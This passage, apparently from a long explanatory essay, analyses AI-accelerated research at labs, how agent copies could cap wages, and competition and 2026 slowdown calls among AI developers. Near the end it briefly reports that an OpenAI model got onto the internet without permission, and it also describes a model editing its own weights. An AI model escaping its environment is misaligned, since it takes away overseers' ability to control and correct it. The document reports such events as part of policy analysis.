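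The figure of 1.9 also depends on how METR analysed the scores. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different methods and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the change. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and agents may be improving faster at these than at other work. Cunningham and colleagues expect such narrow acceleration to come first, since agents can practise these tasks with immediate feedback.

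Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. His agreement is some reassurance, although he helps run the company whose data are in question.

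In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### What caused the faster progress

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that the developer's training compute did not start growing faster, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

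Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that research compute matters as well as training compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. To double progress through AI labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much of it. If the company also increased research compute, doubling both would be enough, and labour would account for only 55% of the acceleration. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves about 44% for AI, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

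METR also saw no significant bottleneck, including in compute for experiments, that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. If Anthropic kept adding research chips, it could have avoided a bottleneck that would appear with fixed compute. The company can keep accelerating this way for as long as it can buy enough chips, but that would not show that software can accelerate on its own.

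Even the full doubling would be hard to explain with the growth equation alone. If software efficiency triples each year, two years of progress would make software nine times as efficient, which is about three doublings. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, three doublings would speed up growth by only about a quarter. More likely, agents took over or assisted with much more of the research during the year. That shift can speed up progress a great deal while it is happening, but once agents do all the work, any further acceleration has to come from better agents or more of them.

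### How much of the research agents do

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company reported in September 2026 that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It used its own models to make the ratings, so the index is not an independent measurement.

By Amdahl's law, the research would have been only 1.35 times as fast even if the 26% that Claude led had taken no time. Most of a twofold speed-up would therefore have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI mainly assists researchers, and that fully autonomous contributions might soon play a larger role.

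The possible gain rises steeply as the share of research that is automated approaches 100%, and at 99% research could be 100 times as fast. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude could be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This extrapolation depends on the remaining work being no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads.

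One speed-up may not lead to the next. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks apples but can reach only the low branches. The agent quickly finds the easy improvements and leaves the harder ones to people. A more capable model would find more of them, so any slowdown might last only until the next release. Human review can also hold up the rest of the work, as it did at Anthropic when its agents began to write more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

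OpenAI uses a different milestone, an "automated research intern", which is a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had built one. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

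*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) found no disclosed system that set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. It also noted that leading developers do not report systematically on how much of their research is automated or how much compute AI-directed experiments use. Without these figures, it is hard to compare Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's intern or to know whether METR's result applies to other companies.

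A personal blog post, therandomarchivist's *2027*, reports two later company statements, neither of which includes a measure of how much faster research has become. According to the post, OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement.

### Whether gains build on one another

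For one speed-up to lead to the next, an agent has to keep its improvements and use them to find further ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change. It concludes that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

A November 2026 experiment shows the difference between improving once and improving repeatedly. Researchers at the University of Illinois and five other US universities gave an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The model had practice maths problems with graded answers and could test an edit up to 20 times, but it could not use training tools. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems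 from 57.2% to 63.8%.

This is a more direct form of self-modification than rewriting a kernel, but in eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the experiment did not test whether an improved model was better at improving itself. To test that, researchers would have to start each session from the previous session's weights and see whether later edits brought larger gains or took less time to find.

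## What copies do to wages, prices and output

Once an agent can do a task as well as a person, an employer can get more of that work by paying for more compute. Employers then have no reason to pay a person more for the task than the compute would cost, so the price of compute caps the task's wage. The effect on wages in general is harder to predict because it depends on which tasks agents cannot do, how well the economy can manage with less of those tasks, and how fast companies can add chips and power.

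### The compute ceiling

For any task that an agent can do as well as a person:

highest hourly wage = tokens needed for an hour of human work × price per token

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40 an hour, and an agent needs 400,000 tokens for work that takes her an hour. At $25 per million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6's standard price for output, the agent costs $10. If any employer can use the agent, she can't charge more than $10 an hour for that work. If the agent needed the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 typically used on METR's software tasks, the most she could charge would be between $2.50 and $25 an hour. These figures may be lower, because providers usually charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes.

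The ceiling limits only what the bookkeeper can earn from bookkeeping. If she can earn $35 an hour advising clients in person, she will do that and leave the books to agents. Her pay falls to the ceiling only if agents can also do the other jobs open to her, although it may fall part of the way if many other bookkeepers become advisers too.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out this logic for hypothetical "uploads", people whose scanned brains run as software. In his example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer is willing to copy herself whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. She keeps making copies until contract lawyers' wages fall to the lowest she would accept. A few such uploads would bring down wages for every contract lawyer, and a large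 fraction of the profession would then be copies of one person.

A language-model agent doesn't have even this minimum. Its owner can profitably run another copy whenever the work brings in more than the compute costs. Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job must fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two producers to compete for the job. Training adds little when there are many copies. If a developer spends $500 million on training and runs 100,000 instances for a year, training adds 57 cents to the cost of each hour an instance runs. A lack of competition could add much more, because a company with the only capable agent can charge just under the human wage.

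Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so people who owned shares in the firms that lent money to uploads could stop working and still get richer. He advised readers to depend less on wages and acquire other assets. In a later conversation described on Econlib, Hanson agreed that human consumption could stay well above subsistence even after wages had fallen to that level. People with no assets besides their ability to work would benefit little.

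### What a finished task costs

The price of tokens is only part of the price of finished work, because agents fail and someone has to check what they produce. If each attempt costs c in tokens and v to check, and succeeds with probability p, a completed task costs on average:

(c + v) / p

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent succeeds half the time, and an employee who earns $40 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt. A completed task then costs about $33 instead of $10, not far below the bookkeeper's wage. If the token price fell by 90%, the cost of the task would fall by only 54%, to about $15. Even if tokens were free, checking would still cost about $13 per completed task unless it became faster or the agent became more reliable.

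Operators also tend to use more tokens as they give agents harder work. A team of agents like Anthropic's uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. A customer who switched from chats to such teams would pay 1.5 times as much per question even if the token price fell tenfold, though the answer would probably be better.

Using agents to port Bun cost about $165,000 and, by Sumner's estimate, replaced 6,000 hours of engineering. That is roughly $27.50 for each hour saved, while an engineer might have cost $100 an hour. This comparison leaves out Sumner's own time, and Bun's automatic tests kept v unusually low.

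The software company that He and colleagues studied spent $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or only about $5 for each hour of a 160-hour working month. The agents did some tasks and left others to the developers, which can make the remaining work more valuable.

### When one task holds back the rest

Suppose each solar-panel installation needs ten hours of design and ten hours of fitting. A town has 100 designers and 100 fitters, each working 40 hours a week at $50 an hour. Together they complete 400 installations a week at $1,000 each.

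Agents then learn to do an hour's worth of human design work for $1. Output doesn't rise, because the fitters can still complete only 400 installations. Design now costs $10 per installation, so if customers keep paying $1,000, competition for fitters can raise their pay to $99 an hour. Human designers can't charge more than $1 an hour for the work they used to do.

Some of them will retrain. If all 100 become fitters, the town can complete 800 installations a week, but the price has to fall to attract the extra customers. At $600 per installation, a fitter earns $59 an hour. Output has doubled, and every worker earns more than before, not counting the time and money spent on retraining. But if robots then learn to fit panels for $5 an hour, the ceiling applies to fitting too, and the wage gain disappears.

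Most work is less rigid than this, since a firm can often use a little more of one input to make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At 0, the firm needs fixed proportions, as in the example. Below 1, every task remains essential, and even unlimited output from some tasks produces only a finite total. If agents provide unlimited output in tasks that account for a share s of all costs, total output is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)):

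| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if σ is 0.5 | Output if σ is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.01 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.26 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.6 times |

The lower value is the one Demirer and colleagues estimated for software.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the whole economy on such "weak links". Their key assumption is that σ is well below 1. They find that in American industries, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in American business up to 2023 would not have happened.

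Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth still reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes head to infinity around 2060, but growth becomes explosive only once machines take over the last weak-link tasks. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth cannot accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of these tasks.

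Jones and Tonetti call the measurement behind the historical part "heroic", since they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over each year. They also describe the numbers as preliminary. Other economists disagree about the next ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth and another that it will add 0.7 points. After a decade, the economy would be about 1% larger than it would be without AI under the first estimate and about 7% larger under the second.

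### A race between automation and investment

Weak links protect wages only while people are the scarce input in those tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask what happens as fewer such tasks remain. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task a person can. Their key assumption is that tasks differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them, and that machines become able to do more demanding tasks over time.

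With a fixed stock of capital, wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads. Early automation makes the economy more productive, and people concentrate on the tasks machines can't do. Later, so few of those tasks are left that competition for them pushes wages down. In one illustration, where the effective supply of capital is ten times that of labour, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. By the time machines can do 91%, people are doing the same tasks as machines for the same return.

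Investment can delay this or prevent it, because more machines make the remaining human work scarcer. The outcome therefore depends on a race between automation and the growth of capital. With the paper's main parameters, its formulas give these long-run results when some tasks always remain beyond machines:

| Share of remaining human-only tasks automated each year | Yearly wage growth |
|---|---|
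| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

The exact percentages depend on the assumption that machines are very productive, so they are not forecasts. But the pattern explains how economists can believe both that automation has raised wages for two centuries and that faster automation might lower them.

If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much is saved. In a scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then fall before it is complete, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. The paper's parameters imply a final wage a little over a third of the starting one. If full automation takes five years, wages fall after about three. In a mixed scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse in this scenario too, but recover from about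 the ninth year as investment catches up.

Two additions to the model have opposite effects on whether labour stays scarce. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, capital can't keep growing, and labour eventually stops being scarce, even if machines still can't do some tasks. A society could keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, but it would produce less.

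### When compute can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, starts where Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios end. He assumes that compute can do all valuable work at some finite cost and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into "bottlenecks", which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, which need not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

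Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may still help with it. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human work, and A is the value of what one unit of compute produces. A worker whose job would otherwise take 5 units of compute earns 5A. People can still do supplementary work, but it can't pay more than the compute needed to replace them costs, or machines would take it over.

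The share of income that goes to workers is then H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. At the low end of Restrepo's range for the human brain, 10¹⁶ operations a second, H is about 8 × 10²⁵ for 8 billion people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI compute at about 10²² operations a second in 2025, so workers would still receive nearly all income. If compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips has done, their share would fall to half in about seven and a half years and to 8% two years later.

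However, an agent may need much less compute than the brain to do a person's work. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹² operations a second to write 10 tokens a second. If one such instance could replace a person at everything, H would be 5,000 times smaller and the workers' share would already be about 60%. The timing depends mostly on when agents can do all the work and on how much compute they need for the hardest parts of it.

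Workers' share of income can shrink without their pay falling. Restrepo shows that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as in an economy with no compute. Workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to keep them. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, which starts from an economy that already has machines. Wages in that model also fall no further than what people could produce without machines, but today's workers use a great deal of machinery, so their pay could fall a long way before it reached that floor.

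The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone without AI would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand those supplies, and that the sum of wages and land income would still rise. That helps workers only if they own some of the land. His result also concerns the total, so people with some skills can lose while others gain.

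Critics mostly dispute the premise that compute can do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* points out that many physical tasks are harder for machines than mathematics. If automating these tasks takes enough compute, people can keep doing them for a long time, or permanently if compute stops growing, and workers keep a positive share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will stay essential for directing agents, checking their work and taking legal responsibility for it, since unchecked agents can produce output that only appears valuable. The doubling of reviewers' workload at He and colleagues' company is consistent with this for now. But if compute could also check work reliably, wages for checking would be capped, as they would be for any other task compute can do.

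### What comparative advantage proves

Some economists expect people to keep paid work even if AI is better at everything. Smith (2024) bases this on comparative advantage in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties gain if each does what it is best at relative to its other options. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from his deals.

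Smith treats scarce compute like the venture capitalist's time. Suppose an AI using one unit of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour of medical work, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it for medicine produces $1,000 less. It makes sense to use the compute for engineering and leave the medical work to the human doctor.

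This holds as long as compute stays that scarce. As companies add compute to engineering, they complete the most valuable projects first, so each additional unit is worth less. Once another unit is worth less than $1,000 in engineering, companies gain more by using some compute for medicine too. Restrepo makes the same point about trade between countries, where a large enough country produces both goods and sets their prices.

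The human doctor can still find work, because each hour she works saves a fifth of a unit of compute. Her pay follows the price of compute. At $1,000 a unit she earns $200 an hour, at $100 she earns $20, and at $10 she earns $2. Comparative advantage holds in all three cases, since hiring her at those rates costs no more than the compute she saves. It implies that some mutually beneficial trade remains, but it doesn't guarantee that her wage will cover food and housing.

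Smith answers that compute won't become cheap in this sense. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society demands more AI, so the value of compute in its best use keeps rising. In Restrepo's basic model, doubling compute only doubles production, so the value of each unit of compute settles at A, and wages stop growing while output keeps growing. When Restrepo lets AI do science too, each unit of compute becomes more productive over time. His equation then implies that wages keep rising, though more slowly than output. Smith's optimistic case therefore depends on steady technological progress or a lasting limit on compute.

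Limited land and energy could lower wages even if capital grows as fast as the labour supply. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) uses a standard formula in which output is A × L^a × K^b × W^c. A is technology, L is labour, including agents, K is capital, W is land, and the three exponents add up to 1. If the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and agents multiply the labour supply by ten while nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21%, because each worker still has less land. Technology would have to improve by 26% to offset that fall.

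Barnett thinks technology may well improve faster than that for many years. In the long run, he expects it to reach physical limits while agents keep multiplying. In an economy of people alone, wages can't stay below subsistence, because the workforce would shrink. Agents remove that floor if they need fewer resources than a human body. He guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below human subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125. These are personal judgements, not results of the formula.

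Smith accepts much of this. When he republished his essay, he added that comparative advantage protects people only if AI faces a limit that people don't. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land and human care that had other uses, and their numbers collapsed. He suggests laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

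### How long chips and power stay scarce

Smith doubts that energy will be the main limit. He expects compute to remain scarce, citing Rock's law, by which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. So far, though, the stock of AI chips has grown more than threefold a year despite rising factory costs.

Li and Bye estimate that the world's AI hardware at the end of 2027 could run leading models for as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees work. If the stock of hardware kept growing 3.3-fold a year, agents could match the working hours of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers one to three years after that. Not all of those hours would be useful work, but a shortage of chips alone still seems likely to protect wages only temporarily in tasks that agents can do.

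Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute, but its supply can limit how much compute companies install. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server and the cooling draw another 700 watts, an hour of use takes 1.4 kilowatt-hours, or about 14 cents of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, doubling the price of electricity would add only about 5% to the cost. But a million more chips would need 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and power companies can take years to build and connect that much supply.

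Such shortages push up the price of compute, which raises both the ceiling on wages and the profits of those who already own chips. Korinek and Suh expect these profits to fall to ordinary levels once enough chips exist, though that may take a long time.

Whether compute or model ability is the main limit also affects how suddenly wages change. In Restrepo's model, if compute is the main limit, companies start with the tasks that are cheapest to automate, and workers move gradually to others. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting only for better models, a new ability spreads at once. Workers whose last remaining task it covers suddenly stop being scarce, while those whose tasks the models still can't do may earn unusually high pay until the next release.

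## Competition between the firms and states that own agents

While chips are scarce, much of the income from agents goes to whoever owns the chips and models. How much one owner can keep depends on its rivals. Leading developers have so far been only months apart. In 2026, several of their chief executives called for the whole industry to slow down.

### A firm that can copy its best worker

A company can put an outstanding human engineer in only one job. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company staffed entirely by AGIs, which could put copies of its best engineer in every engineering job. It could afford to train that engineer in many fields because thousands of copies would share the cost. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy a different project.

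Management would change even more. In Patel's example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace 30,000 middle managers and review every change to the company's code. The copies all share his goals, and a central copy collects what the others learn. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on compute for that central copy, since one good decision could be worth billions. But he is only "25% sure" that automated firms will work roughly like this.

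Reading everything the agents write would be affordable. If 10,000 agents each write 864,000 tokens a day, and reading costs $5 per million tokens, reading it all once costs about $43,000 a day, a fifth of the cost of writing it at $25 per million. However, no single instance could hold all that text at once. If the central copy has room for a million tokens, it can fit about 100 tokens, or 75 words, from each agent per day. It would have to rely on summaries, as chief executives do now. Dwarkesh expects it to absorb some knowledge directly into its weights instead, which at present requires retraining.

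Copies of one manager would also share that manager's mistakes, so a single misjudgement about what customers want could affect every division at once. Dwarkesh accepts that a very large firm can lose touch with its market, but he expects profits and losses to keep correcting such errors.

He also predicts that automated firms will be larger. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm grows when organising work internally costs less than buying it from others, and copies of an agent that communicate easily would lower the internal cost. Tests of agents by Kim and colleagues don't yet support this prediction, because teams of agents given the same compute as a single agent did worse on most kinds of work.

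Even if copying works perfectly, rivals may be able to rent the same model and chips. An excellent AI engineer gives a car company no advantage if every other car company runs copies of it. Dwarkesh argues that the advantage would then come from things rivals can't rent. General Motors could run engineers as good as Tesla's, but it wouldn't have Tesla's self-driving model or driving data. An AI developer that keeps its best model for its own use has a similar advantage over its customers.

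### What a lead is worth

If an owner gets a new kind of agent m months before its rival, and the agent works s times as fast as the people it replaces, the owner can use the lead to do work that would have taken those people up to m × s months. At 10 to 100 times human speed, the range Amodei gives for his "country of geniuses", the limit for a four-month lead would be 40 to 400 months of work.

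In this example, a company that designs engines gets agents that think 25 times as fast as its engineers, four months before its rival gets them. The table adds one limit at a time.

| Assumption | Work done in four months |
|---|---|
| Agents do everything 25 times as fast | 100 months |
| A tenth of each project's original time is waiting, which stays the same | 29 months |
| The company has enough compute to use agents on only half its projects | 17 months |

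Meanwhile, if the rival has only human engineers, it does four months of work, and the company pulls about 13 months ahead. If the rival's older agents make it three times as fast as before, it does 12 months of work, and the company gains less than five. Making the new agents think twice as fast again would add only two months of work, while buying enough compute for the other half of the projects would add nearly 13.

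The gain can be smaller still for a product that improves only through use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan argues that self-driving cars and booking agents have to fail in real conditions before they can learn from those failures. Developers have to wait for the failures to happen, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

A temporary lead becomes lasting if its owner uses the extra work to secure something the rival can't quickly copy, such as a patent or a large order of chips. An AI developer could use the time to build a better successor model. A state could search another country's computers for weaknesses and exploit them before that country had agents good enough to find and repair them. States may therefore value a short lead more than companies, which can usually still sell their product if they come second.

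### How rivals catch up

Theft is the fastest way to close a lead, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model in minutes or hours and needs only the chips to run it. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Rivals can also imitate a model by training their own on its output, a method called distillation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If so, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers, and its lead grows by less than it hopes.

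Open-weight models show how long catching up takes. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it compared the best open-weight model with past leading models and found the latest date on which the leader was not significantly better. The average lag was six months when Epoch instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the leader's.

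Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that leading companies don't always release their strongest models. The average capability gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities as of October.

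For many customers, a model that is a few months behind is good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. That limits what a leading AI company can charge for those tasks. But an older model isn't good enough for a company defending itself against an attacker who has the newest one.

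A lead of constant length also becomes more valuable when progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, a follower four months behind lacks as much progress as one eight months behind did before.

### A race for milliseconds

Stock traders have competed on machine speed for two decades. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measures the results of this competition for a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, which both track the S&P 500 share index. When the price of one moves, the price of the other is out of date for an instant. The first trader to react can buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference.

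These opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The typical profit on each one hardly changed, so the race raised the speed a trader needed to win them without using them up. This one pair was worth an estimated $75 million a year. One company spent around $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13.

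The public gained prices that matched a few milliseconds sooner, but ordinary investors paid much of the cost. Dealers who offer to buy and sell lose money whenever a faster trader trades at their outdated price, so they charge everyone a wider margin. The trading firms as a group would also have been better off without the spending on speed, but a firm that stopped alone would have lost the trades to faster rivals.

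Budish and his co-authors proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them in auctions held, for instance, every 100 milliseconds. A trader who is 3 milliseconds faster would then have an advantage only when news arrived in the last 3 milliseconds before an auction, which is 3% of the time. This would give traders little reason to buy fast equipment, without banning it.

Competition between owners of agents resembles the race between high-frequency traders where one side's gain is another's loss, as in trading, some advertising, and attacks on computers. Much other work differs because speed can produce something useful, which a faster trading cable does not. Faster agents might find a useful drug years earlier, and patients would benefit whichever company won. The competition could also do a different kind of harm. High-frequency traders imposed a small cost on each trade, but a developer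 that cuts short its safety tests could cause an accident that affects people who never dealt with it.

### Why each owner may delegate too much

An owner that wants to use its agents' full speed has to stop checking some of their decisions. If a shop's manager approves price changes once a day while a competitor's agent changes prices every minute, the shop loses sales between approvals. The manager may decide to let an agent set the prices, even if the owners of both shops would prefer to have people do it.

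The table shows a firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, in an invented case with one rival. A firm that delegates to agents wins customers from a slower rival, but unchecked agents cause accidents that hurt both firms.

| | Rival checks decisions | Rival delegates them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm checks decisions | 10 | 4 |
| Firm delegates them | 12 | 6 |

The firm earns $2 million more by delegating, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both delegate and earn $6 million each, instead of the $10 million each would earn if neither delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same term for the position of AI developers.

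The outcome depends on who pays for accidents. If a court made each firm pay $3 million a year more for harm that its unchecked agents caused, delegating would earn $9 million or $3 million, and both firms would do better to keep checking. Customers or skilled staff who prefer careful firms could have the same effect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He reports that when recruits told rival companies which safety practices had persuaded them to join Anthropic, those companies took more interest in the practices. But he admits that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field.

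### Calls to slow down in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma predicts this, since a firm without a lead has the most to lose by stopping alone.

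On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures by Willison's account. According to Fortune (2026), it stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter did not ask for a pause. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, as writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

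Governments did have some power to intervene. Fortune reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures delayed the use of finished models, while the letter was about how fast companies develop new ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. It proposes that companies give outside evaluators the access an employee has, and that democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Outside evaluators matter in a prisoner's dilemma because a firm has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing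 the same.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Altman also agreed to admit evaluators. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as saying that companies don't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before they start.

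Political leaders were much less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. It had some grounds for suspicion, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The two governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged American companies to take steps similar to the first step in Amodei's plan.

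Two companies have since slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after one of its models got onto the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI writes that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

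The six-week delay is large compared with the leads developers have over one another. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic did not stop its smaller experiments, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News. Meanwhile, Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November.

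Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on its successors. Amodei wants a law that requires everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company trained a new model every six months and could do nothing useful during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by a third to a half. The real delay would be shorter because older models could continue the research. Like the proposed auctions for shares, the rule would reduce the reward for being slightly faster, but only if it covered every serious competitor.

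OpenAI proposes limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text, that would rise as safety methods improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI relies on an agreement among developers and does not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

Verification is already proving difficult. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Some critics also distrust the motive for regulating frontier developers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulation would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Such rules can still reduce accidents, so the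 details matter, such as whether a small company could afford to comply.

### A few owners or many

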